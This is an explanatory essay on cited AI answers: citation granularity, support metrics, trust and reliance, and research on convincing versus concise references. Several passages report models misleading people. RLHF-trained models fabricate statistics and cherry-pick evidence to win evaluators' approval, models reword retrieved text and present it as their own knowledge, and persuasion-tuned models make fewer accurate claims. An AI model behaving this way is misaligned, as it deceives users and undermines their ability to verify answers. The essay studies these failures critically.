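# Convincing or Concise: How Supporting Evidence in AI Answers Affects Users' Trust

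## How AI answers show their evidence

A cited answer is a language model's response that links its statements to web pages, documents or quoted passages. Search engines and chat assistants now routinely produce such answers. The links let readers check the statements against evidence, which matters because a language model can write false sentences as fluently as true ones, and readers cannot tell them apart from the text alone.

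It is harder to decide how much evidence to attach. Users may doubt a single clipped line because it proves little without the surrounding text, but they may not read a long passage. Designers want evidence that is complete enough to persuade and short enough to check in a few seconds. It is unclear whether they can have both, or how users respond when they can't.

### From question to cited answer

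Commercial systems differ in detail but follow much the same process. According to Google's developer documentation, a Gemini model first assesses whether a web search would improve the answer. If so, it generates and runs one or more queries, processes the results, and writes a reply. The system returns the reply with annotations, each containing a web address and two numbers that mark where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. An interface can use these to build a clickable link.

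OpenAI documents a similar tool that also lets the model open a page and search within it. The company notes that the model often consults more pages than it cites, so a user who follows every link often won't see everything that went into the answer. Anthropic's *Citations* feature works on documents that the user or developer supplies. It splits each document into sentences, the model cites one or more consecutive sentences, and the feature returns their exact text next to the claim. The user can then read the evidence without opening the document.

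AI systems that cite outside material usually retrieve it before writing the answer. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 research papers on text generation with evidence, 126 of which give the model outside material to cite. In 58% of those 126, the system retrieves the material first and writes from it. Another 20% place the evidence directly in the prompt, and 18% have the model write an answer and then search for evidence to support it.

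In an invented example, a user asks when the lighthouse at Harwick changed to electric light. The system answers, "The Harwick lighthouse changed from oil to electric light in 1931." Below the answer, it shows a passage: "The keeper put out the oil lamp for the last time in the spring of 1931, when the mains cable reached the headland." That passage is the reference, and the forty-page history of Harwick harbour it comes from is the source.

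An AI answer and its evidence can vary in length independently. A five-paragraph answer could have one-sentence references, and a one-sentence answer could link to a forty-page source. An experiment that shortens answers therefore does not directly test the effect of shortening references.

Citation granularity is the size of the unit that a system cites. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of papers use citations to whole documents, 40% to paragraphs, 12% to single sentences and 2% to individual tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A paper can count in more than one category. These are shares of research papers, not of the answers people see, and the survey's search ended in February 2025. Sentence-level citation grew from two papers in 2023 to twelve in 2024. Verbatim quotation goes back at least to GopherCite, a 2022 system trained to quote its evidence.

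A citation to a whole document is easy to produce but laborious to check. If an answer links to the Harwick history, the user must find one sentence in forty pages, and that search takes more time and effort than reading the sentence and matching it to the statement. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide calls document-level citation "not very precise" and warns that exact line ranges are more difficult for the model. It recommends blocks of text about a paragraph long as the default for most systems. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used 100-word passages, partly because people can verify them more easily and partly because more of them fit into the model's limited input.

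### Support, and how researchers test it

A reference supports a statement when, read in context, it establishes that statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test this by putting "According to this passage" in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. Their example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though the paragraph doesn't give it.

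The Harwick reference also requires a little work from the reader. It does not name the lighthouse, so the reader needs to know that the source is about Harwick, and also has to infer that the mains cable powered the new light. Most people would do both without noticing, but these steps can still raise doubts that a longer reference would have prevented.

A supported answer can also be false. If the harbour history has the wrong year, an answer that repeats it is fully supported but wrong. Rashkin and colleagues accept this and leave the quality of the source to separate measures. Conversely, an answer can be right even when the linked passage has nothing to do with it. A user who finds that a citation holds up has learned something useful, but can't conclude from that alone that the answer is correct.

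Checking support by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model instead. The usual choice is a natural language inference model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a sentence into one premise and use the sentence as the hypothesis. The model outputs 1 if the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if it does not. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) reports that some later work uses a general language model instead.

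To test GPT-4o as a judge of support, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared its grades with those of trained human assessors on answers from 45 system submissions. Both graded support as full, partial (the passage backs some of the sentence) or none. Their grades matched exactly in 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch. The match rose to 72% when the humans saw the model's grade first, but some of that rise may only mean that they followed it.

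GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors. On the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage, it found no support in 18%, while the humans found none in 35%. This does not necessarily mean that automatic tests overrate the systems, because an independent human who re-read 537 pairs agreed better with GPT-4o than with the original assessor.

From judgements of this kind researchers compute two scores, which Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define as follows:

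- Citation recall is the number of statements that their citations fully support, divided by the number of statements that need support.
- Citation precision is the number of citations that support their statement, divided by the number of all citations.

Suppose the Harwick answer has four sentences and five links. Three sentences each have one link to a passage that fully supports them, and the fourth sentence has no link. The other two links lead to pages about other lighthouses. Recall is then 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. The two scores need to be read together, because a system could raise its recall by citing every page on the internet for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. Liu and colleagues also count citations that support a sentence jointly. If a sentence says that cycling helps the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one page supports the first claim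 and another the second, both citations count.

Gao and colleagues' definition of citation precision reflects a conflict between evidence that convinces and evidence that is quick to check. They count a citation as irrelevant only if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it. They want high precision because it spares users from reading irrelevant passages. But they deliberately do not require the smallest possible set of citations, since human writers often cite redundant sources to look more credible, and readers may welcome several sources for something like medical advice.

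A system can do well on correctness and badly on citation. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT's correctness score was about the same whether it wrote from retrieved passages (40.4) or from memory, with citations added afterwards (38.3). But its citation recall was 73.6% with the first method and 26.7% with the second.

In the four search engines that Liu and colleagues audited in early 2023, citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Newer systems have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web at length and write a cited report. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported the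 specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the rates for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

The exact levels should be treated with some caution. Onweller and colleagues scored uncertain cases as failures, and they applied a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which may be more than the link was meant to cover. Results also vary across tests. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, whereas *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which it ranged from 78% to 94%. A working link to a relevant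 page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim, but it is about all a user can confirm at a quick glance.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Credibility, trust and reliance describe different ways evidence can affect users. Credibility is how believable an answer or a source appears, whether or not it is right. Trust is the user's belief that a system or an answer is dependable, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the user's behavior, here accepting or rejecting the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also separates trust from reliance, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

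In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and argue that researchers cannot tell from trust ratings whether people rely on the advice when they should. A person may give high trust ratings to a system that happens to agree with them, or may have to depend on a system they distrust.

Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that underreliance can do as much harm, although researchers have studied it less. The table below shows both for an imaginary user who receives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong. At first the user accepts half of them at random. Then something about the answers, perhaps a longer list of links, raises the user's trust, and the user accepts four in five, still at random.

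| Answer | User's decision | Name | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct reliance | 35 | 56 |
| Right | Rejects | Underreliance | 35 | 14 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Overreliance | 15 | 24 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct rejection | 15 | 6 |

Higher trust raises the number of good decisions (correct reliance plus correct rejection) from 50 to 62, but only because the system is mostly right. If only 30 of the 100 answers had been right, the same rise in trust would have cut good decisions from 50 to 38. Even when the system is mostly right, the user now believes 24 false answers instead of 15, and if the questions are about drug doses, the harm from those extra errors outweighs the benefit. An experiment that finds a feature raises trust therefore has not yet shown whether the feature helps users.

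The imaginary user's discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, never improved. One common way to measure discrimination is to pick one right and one wrong answer at random and check how often the user was more confident in the right one. A user who is more confident in the right one only half the time is doing no better than chance, however confident they feel overall. A user with good discrimination might accept 63 of the 70 right answers and only 6 of the 30 wrong ones. This user accepts fewer answers than the trusting user in the table (69 against 80) but makes more good decisions (87 against 62).

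If a user already believed an answer, their accepting it doesn't show that the AI influenced them. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. This makes the AI's effect easier to measure, but it poorly represents someone who asks a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer yet.

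Rejecting correct help and accepting wrong advice can both be rare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with the help of two AI systems. The teams passed up correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, however, the share of initially correct teams that gave up their answer rose above 10%. Agreement made the answer look better supported than it was, and several links under one sentence could plausibly do the same.

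## What "convincing" and "concise" mean and how they are scored

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, named the two sides of this conflict convincingness and conciseness, and tried to train a model whose references have both. Their systems answer factual questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and attach references to the sentences of the answer. An external reference is an excerpt copied word for word from one of the passages. An internal reference is a statement the model writes from memory, with a confidence score, so there is no source page for a user to open.

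Shen and colleagues call a reference convincing if it avoids raising doubts in the reader about its truth, and concise if it takes the reader little effort to verify. They illustrate the conflict between the two with a question about how many times Ross Geller got divorced in the sitcom *Friends*. One reference is a 13-word sentence saying he married three times and divorced three times. It is easy to check, but they consider it doubtful because it gives no background or supporting detail. Another, at 61 words, is convincing because it names the three wives in order, but it also covers Ross's insecure personality, his love of dinosaurs and his catchphrase. A 37-word version still names the wives but leaves out the description of his personality.

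In this example, a little editing removes much of the conflict between being convincing and being concise. The longest version can be cut by 24 words without removing anything that supports the answer. Cutting another 24 would weaken that support, because those words include the names of the wives, which let a reader count the divorces.

### The two scoring guides

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gives both scores on a scale from 1 to 5, with a short explanation. This table condenses its instructions.

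| Score | Convincingness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No logical errors; fully objective; tightly connected; rich and relevant detail | Every sentence is relevant |
| 4 | No major logical errors; neutral; mostly coherent; substantial evidence | Most sentences are relevant, a few are mildly off the point |
| 3 | Minor inconsistencies; may lean towards the subjective; loosely connected; adequate detail | Relevant and irrelevant content in balance; moderate effort |
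| 2 | Some weak reasoning; noticeable bias; rather scattered; vague or insufficient evidence | Many sentences are off the point; significant effort |
| 1 | Several errors or contradictions; emotional or subjective; highly scattered; too little information | Most of the text is irrelevant or distracting |

Before scoring convincingness, the researchers mask every name in the reference so that the scoring model cannot use prior knowledge of the people and places involved. The score is meant to depend on how a passage reads, not on whether it is right. The guide also doesn't include the statement that the reference is supposed to support, so a well-written passage about the wrong subject could get a 5.

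For conciseness, the scoring model does receive the question and the answer. It marks each sentence of the reference as positive if it helps answer the question, neutral if it is tangential, and negative if it distracts. The example in its instructions is a five-sentence document that gets a 4 for the question of how many championships Lionel Messi has won. The opening sentence, on his birth and profession, is positive because it establishes who the document is about. The sentence on his parents' jobs is negative. Two sentences on championships, his first in 2005 and the World Cup in 2022, are positive, and the last sentence, on his hopes for the future, is neutral or slightly negative.

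Conciseness differs from average relevance. The opening sentence of the Messi document gives his birthplace, which has no bearing on his championships, so the sentence would score lower on relevance alone. But without an introduction, a reader may have to find out who the passage describes, which also takes effort. Word count is a poor measure of conciseness for the same reason. The shortest reference in the *Friends* example, "Rose was married 3 times," takes a second or two to read, but the reader then has to work out whether Rose is a misspelling of Ross and whether all three marriages ended in divorce.

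The conciseness guide also has gaps. It penalises distraction but not length, so a passage of twenty relevant sentences could score 5 even though it takes far longer to read than a passage of two. Reading and checking times need to be measured separately, and Shen and colleagues did not measure them. A document can also score well without containing the answer. The Messi document gets 4 out of 5, but it mentions only a first championship and a recent one and gives no total. Someone could read it quickly and still be unable to check an answer of "forty".

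### Three volunteers

To find out whether the automatic scores match human judgement, Shen and colleagues asked three unpaid volunteers, all fluent in English, to rate 100 examples each on how trustworthy the references were and how difficult they were to verify. The researchers took one volunteer's ratings as the standard and calculated how closely the other ratings correlated with them. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings have a perfect linear relation and rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

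| Compared with the first volunteer | Convincingness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Second volunteer | 0.58 | 0.74 |

This is fair evidence that the automatic scores track one person's judgement nearly as well as another person does, but it doesn't show much more. Even if the calculation used all 100 examples, the 95% confidence interval around 0.53 runs from about 0.37 to 0.66, so the scores could track that judgement as well as the second volunteer does or much worse. The comparison also leaves out the third volunteer. And 0.58 is not high agreement between two people, since one person's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the other's. If readers differ this much over what is convincing, a score that perfectly matched one reader's judgement would still be wrong for many others.

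The volunteers rated references but did not use the system, and nobody measured whether their trust in it changed. Shen and colleagues write in their introduction that concise references increase users' trust by making verification easier. This is plausible, but they assume it without testing it.

Some older evidence suggests that a model's rating of how convincing a passage is can be a poor guide to how the passage affects a model's answer. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web paragraphs on both sides. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the answer took its side. When they asked the model to rate each paragraph from 1 to 5 instead,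 the ratings had little correlation with the win rates. The models were early ones, and Shen and colleagues need a score that predicts people's judgements, so the finding does not refute their method. It is still a reason to put more weight on the human check, though that check is small, than on the precision of the automatic scores.

### How the training works

Shen and colleagues call their training method INTRALIGN. It produces about 1,000 example responses and trains a model to imitate them.

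1. The researchers find out what the target model, the one they want to train, already knows. They sample several documents and several direct answers from its memory. If any of them is correct, they count the model as knowing the answer. The share of sampled documents that contain the right answer becomes the confidence figure, so four out of five gives 0.8.
2. GPT-4o receives the question, the retrieved passages, the target model's sampled knowledge and the correct answer, and writes several responses. Each response follows a fixed order: a review of the passages, a review of the model's own knowledge, a list of references, and an answer with citations.
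3. Automatic tests reject responses that give a wrong answer or cite references that do not support it, and GPT-4o tries again.
4. The target model receives only the question and the two reviews, and writes its own references and answer. The same tests apply.
5. The researchers rank the surviving responses by convincingness and conciseness and keep the best one for each question.
6. They fine-tune the target model on the chosen responses, with extra weight on the references, the confidence figures and the citation markers.

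The weighting in the last step deals with a practical problem. Fine-tuning normally treats every token alike, and the parts of a response that matter most for citation can be very short. INTRALIGN therefore multiplies each token's contribution to the training loss by a weight that depends on the token's type:

loss = − Σ weight(type of token) × log P(token | input and earlier tokens)

Each token in the reviews and the answer has a weight of 1. The other tokens are weighted so that the references total as much as the reviews and the answer combined, the confidence figures total as much as the references, and the citation markers total as much as the answer. For example, if a response has 200 tokens of review, 50 of answer and 50 of references, the references must total 250, so each of their tokens has a weight of 5. If the confidence figure takes up two tokens, each has a weight of 125.

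Convincingness counts only at step 5, after the automatic tests have removed the wrong and unsupported answers they can detect. This order should prevent persuasive false answers from competing with dull true ones.

However, the researchers never tested the method without step 5, the selection by the two scores, so its contribution is unknown. This is unfortunate because it is the only step that directly targets convincingness and conciseness. They did remove other parts in turn. Training Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter open model, without the weights lowered conciseness from 4.42 to 4.02, convincingness from 3.69 to 3.65, and the share of supported sentences from 79% to 58%, so the weights clearly help with support.

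### Whether the two scores pull apart

The results for Llama-3.1-70B allow a comparison of long and short references. In both settings below, the retrieved passages contain the answer, but in only one did the model also have the answer in memory.

| Setting | Method | Convincingness | Conciseness | Correct answers | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Whole passages | 3.69 | 1.81 | 65% | 44% |
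| | Footnote prompt | 3.43 | 4.10 | 76% | 30% |
| | Memory only | 3.54 | 3.86 | 45% | 78% |
| | Trained model | 3.69 | 4.42 | 86% | 79% |
| Model does not know it | Whole passages | 3.86 | 1.37 | 58% | 43% |
| | Footnote prompt | 3.71 | 4.40 | 68% | 31% |
| | Memory only | 3.82 | 3.09 | 2% | 79% |
| | Trained model | 3.60 | 4.47 | 71% | 60% |

The whole-passage method writes an answer, then cites the most similar passage for each sentence. If no passage is similar enough, the model writes a passage from memory. The footnote prompt instructs an untrained model to put a reference in a footnote after each sentence. The memory-only method does not use the retrieved passages.

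When the model's own knowledge contained the answer, the trained model's short references were as convincing as whole passages and scored 2.6 points higher on conciseness. When it did not, they scored 3.1 points higher on conciseness but 0.26 points lower on convincingness. That loss is larger than the variation between repeated runs, but small on a five-point scale.

The rest of the results show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues report results for three models in three settings, giving nine comparisons between whole passages and selected excerpts. Trained versions of the two Llama models selected the excerpts, as did GPT-4o with a prompt that led it through the same steps. Whole passages scored higher on convincingness in two of the nine comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in six, though some of those gaps were only a few hundredths of a point. Both of the higher scores came in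 the setting where the model's own knowledge did not include the answer.

Even those two wins are hard to interpret, because apparently about half of the references in the whole-passage method were passages the model had written from memory. In the setting where Llama's memory was wrong, whole passages scored 3.86 and references written purely from memory scored 3.82. The whole-passage score may therefore reflect fluent made-up text as much as complete evidence.

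I don't think this table rules out a tension between convincingness and conciseness. The methods differ in much more than the length of their references, and no comparison scores the same piece of evidence at several lengths, as the *Friends* example does. In the first setting, convincingness scores range only from 3.26 to 3.69 across all the methods tried with Llama-3.1-70B, while conciseness ranges from 1.81 to 4.42. Either the methods were about equally convincing, or the score is too coarse to separate them. The trained model also has an advantage because its training examples were chosen using the same two scores that appear in the table.

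### Convincing but untrue, unsupported or one-sided

The memory-only results show that references can be convincing even when the answers are wrong. The researchers selected one set of questions because Llama-3.1-70B failed to answer them from memory, so it is no surprise that this method got only 2% of them right. But its references for these questions scored 3.82 for convincingness, compared with 3.54 for questions the model could answer from memory, and they supported 79% of the sentences in its answers. A user who checked one of these answers against its reference would usually have found a clear, coherent passage that agreed with a wrong answer.

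In a smaller case, the 61-word and 37-word references in the *Friends* example both give the name of Ross's second wife as Emily Lehman, but in the series she is Emily Waltham. The answer, three divorces, is still correct. The scoring model could not have detected the error because the names were masked, and most readers wouldn't notice it.

Style can also make true statements less convincing. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the retrieved passages in the style of Reddit posts and ran a Llama-3.1-8B model on both versions. With the rewritten passages, the convincingness of the model's references fell from 68 to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model also declined to answer 13% of the questions, up from under 1%, even though the answers were still in the passages. The rewriting may have introduced some errors, so style may not explain the whole drop.

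Truth helps to persuade people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant argued for an answer in conversation with people who got no feedback on whether the answer was right. It persuaded them 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% of the time when it was false. The gap is large, but the assistant persuaded people of false answers too often for users to take its persuasiveness as a sign of truth.

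A reference can be convincing and true without supporting the statement it is cited for. For example, an answer might state that the Harwick lighthouse went electric in 1931 but link to a detailed, accurate history of a different lighthouse. Similar mismatches were common with the whole-passage method. On questions that Llama-3.1-70B could answer, only 24% of the sentences linked to a retrieved passage were supported by it, compared with 68% for the trained model, although both methods scored 3.69 for convincingness.

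The hardest failure for a user to catch is evidence that is true and supports the statement but doesn't reflect what else is known. One of the paragraphs that Wan and colleagues collected on aspartame reports a large study in which people who consumed a lot of artificial sweetener had a 13% higher risk of cancer. Another points out that an observational study of this type could not prove that aspartame caused the extra risk, and that regulators who have reviewed the evidence allow its use. If an answer accurately quotes only the first finding, a user can confirm in seconds that the quotation matches the source and still come away with a one-sided picture. Neither scoring guide has a line about evidence on the other side.

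### Evidence with the wrong origin

Shen and colleagues also found that models sometimes reworded content from a retrieved passage and presented it as their own knowledge. They detected this using questions whose answer was in the passages but not in the model's memory. If an internal reference still contained the answer, it had presumably come from a passage. With the whole-passage method, this was true of 15% of internal references for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% for the larger one. Training reduced the rates to 5% and 10.5%.

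The researchers attribute the rewriting to unconvincing passages, and suggest that the larger trained model did it more than the smaller one because it had learned more of the preference for convincing and concise references. Both explanations are reasonable guesses, but the researchers don't break down the published rates by how convincing the original passages were, and some of the cases may be questions the model could answer but got wrong in every sample. They chose not to penalise the rewriting because a good rewrite, they argued, would be more helpful to users. It would be easier to read, but the user loses the link to the page and can then check the statement only against the model.

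*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that, conversely, a model may answer from memory and then attach a plausible, or even correct, citation that had no influence on the answer. Such a citation can still be useful if the page supports the statement, but it doesn't show the user why the model answered as it did.

### Training on what people find convincing

INTRALIGN uses convincingness only to choose among answers that have passed other tests. Many language models learn from human approval more directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, training can reward the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

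Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens under ordinary training. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story. After the model was trained with a reward model built from general user preferences, evaluators accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%, while its correctness hardly changed. The trained model supported its wrong answers with fabricated statistics and cherry-picked fragments of the story.

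The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story. The model in training was given so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It could hardly learn to answer correctly from these examples, so it learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three setups and also switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their repair suggests that this incentive matters most when whoever gives the reward cannot see the evidence. A convincingness score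 based only on a masked reference has much the same limitation, so INTRALIGN's tests for accuracy and support need to come first.

In a newer study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with language models that argued for a position. They trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to choose among candidate replies. For open Llama models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructing a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence also made it more persuasive, but lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% with other prompts to 62%.

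Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion much better, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

Follow-up experiments support the idea that volume matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed opinions more than elite debaters did. The AI replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per reply and to human writing speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Because they imposed both limits together, the experiment cannot separate the effects of length and speed. The arguments were also about policy, and participants were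 not checking references against an answer.

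## Why complete evidence takes longer to check

Shen and colleagues' scores leave open whether a reference must become harder to check as it becomes more convincing. A simple argument suggests that for some claims it must:

1. Evidence supports a claim only if it settles what the claim is about, when it holds and how the facts behind it connect. That often takes several sentences or several sources.
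2. The user has to read every added sentence and match it to the claim.
3. Users will put only so much effort into checking.
4. For some claims, therefore, the shortest sufficient evidence is longer than users will check.

The argument does not establish how many claims need long evidence. If a sentence or two is enough for nearly every claim, designers can mostly ignore the conflict between completeness and quick checking. The argument also concerns complete evidence rather than convincing evidence, so a system could appear to avoid the conflict by showing references that only look sufficient.

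### One answer, two quotations

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. The system answers that the moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km, and cites two quotations. One, from NASA, calls Jupiter's moon Ganymede the largest moon in the solar system. The other gives Ganymede's diameter as 3,270 miles, or 5,268 km.

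A reader who sees only the NASA quotation can confirm that the answer is about the right moon but can't check the figure. The other quotation lets the reader check the figure, but on its own it requires them to know already that Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon. Even with both quotations, the reader must still make the small inference that the largest moon in the solar system is also the largest one around Jupiter.

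Shortening the answer to "5,268 km" wouldn't make it quicker to check. The question still asks about Jupiter's largest moon, so the user needs the same two facts. Splitting the answer into two sentences, each with its own source, would show more clearly which quotation supports which fact, but the user would still have to read both quotations.

The evidence in this example is quick to check. Without their comparisons of Ganymede with Mercury, the two quotations total about 20 words, which almost anyone would read. The example shows that complete evidence can need more than one source, but the conclusion that users won't check it follows only if some claims need far more than 20 words of evidence.

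### Claims that no short quotation can support

GopherCite, an early quoting system, used only one quotation per answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced it, lists several kinds of claim for which this doesn't work.

Negative claims can require a lot of evidence. Hardly any page states that no US president was ever an AI researcher, because nobody has had a reason to write it. To support the claim from ordinary sources, a system would have to show what every president did for a living. Even at one line per person, that makes 45 lines of evidence for an eight-word claim. Statistical claims can require even more. To check that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam", the reader would need a count across all of those articles, because no passage in any of them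 can settle it.

Other claims need several pieces of evidence, and sometimes an explanation of how the conclusion follows from them. The Ganymede answer is a mild example of this.

Cherry-picked quotations, like the one about aspartame, are a different problem because they can fully support the claim. To give a fair picture, the reference must also mention opposing evidence, such as failed attempts to reproduce a study's result, which makes it longer.

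A system that must quote its evidence can go wrong when the true answer is hard to quote. Asked in a test what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Human raters accepted this as supported. Menick and colleagues point out that if no page states that the drink doesn't make wings grow, such a system has nothing to quote for the true answer.

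"Convincing or Concise" suggests adding a second AI system that looks for evidence against the claim. If that system found no president who had worked on AI, the user could accept the claim without reading 45 lines. But the user would have to trust that the system had searched thoroughly, which is also hard to check.

### Why one sentence is often too little

Most questions people ask are easier than these, but a single sentence still often leaves something out. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses an answer that gives 1981 as the year the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. An existing system cites the whole sentence that contains the date. That sentence never names the reef. Its first eight words give the designation and the year, and the other eleven are about threats to the reef.

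Chen and colleagues would drop the irrelevant words and add the nearest earlier clause that names the Great Barrier Reef. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the reference becomes more complete while the trimming offsets at least part of the added length. Of the 800 examples they labelled by hand, half needed text from more than one place, 35% needed only part of a sentence, and 15% needed exactly one whole sentence. They built the collection to cover all three cases, so these shares don't show how common each one is in real use.

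Menick and colleagues compared short and long evidence more directly, although they meant the comparison only as a baseline for GopherCite. They took correct answers to 115 questions that people had typed into Google and paired each answer with Wikipedia evidence of different lengths. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true.

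| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence from the article | 3.5% |
| The article's first sentence | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| A passage chosen by a person, typically a paragraph | 83.5% |

The answers were the same throughout, so the evidence must explain the differences. Showing a paragraph instead of one sentence raised the share of accepted answers by 32 percentage points. Some of that gain probably came from better selection, because a program chose the sentences by word overlap, while a person chose the paragraphs. Even a single, crudely chosen sentence was enough for about half the questions.

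### Larger units of citation

Some systems let a model cite only single sentences, on the theory that these are easiest for people to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested how this restriction affects the citations. They split each source document into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences. The model always received the whole document and cited units by number as it wrote its answer. Four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered 585 questions this way.

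A model that cites larger units usually cites more text, which alone could make its evidence look better. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements that cited about the same number of sentences. For example, they compared statements citing eight separate sentences with statements citing a single block of eight. They scored the citations with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

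The best unit was 4 to 8 sentences long in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and 16 or 32 sentences long in the other four. The smallest available unit was never the best. The table gives the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Sentences cited for a statement | Score with the smallest unit compared | Score with the best unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.59 (2 sentences) |
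| 4–7 | 0.51 (1 sentence) | 0.69 (4 sentences) |
| 8–15 | 0.37 (1 sentence) | 0.67 (8 sentences) |
| 16–31 | 0.40 (2 sentences) | 0.68 (4 sentences) |
| 32–63 | 0.50 (4 sentences) | 0.69 (32 sentences) |

The best unit size also depended on the task. When this model cited 16 to 31 sentences, units of four worked best for questions that combine facts from different documents, and units of sixteen for summaries of government reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best unit matches the text a claim depends on, which is long and continuous in a report but scattered when the facts come from different places. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with unit size.

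These results fit the idea that isolated sentences lose the context that ties them to a claim. However, the scoring favours larger units. Suppose three of eight cited sentences are relevant. Precision is 3/8 if the model cites all eight separately, but 1 if it cites them as one block, because the whole block then counts as relevant even though the reader sees the same text.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that recall, which they score on all the cited text together, also fell at the largest size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence that very large units do harm, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one sentence to four or eight is real. For the 120-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence units to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence units, so the scoring may account for much of the improvement. The scores also depend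 on a language model's judgments, which gave the same F1 score as the researchers' on 81% of 200 sampled statements.

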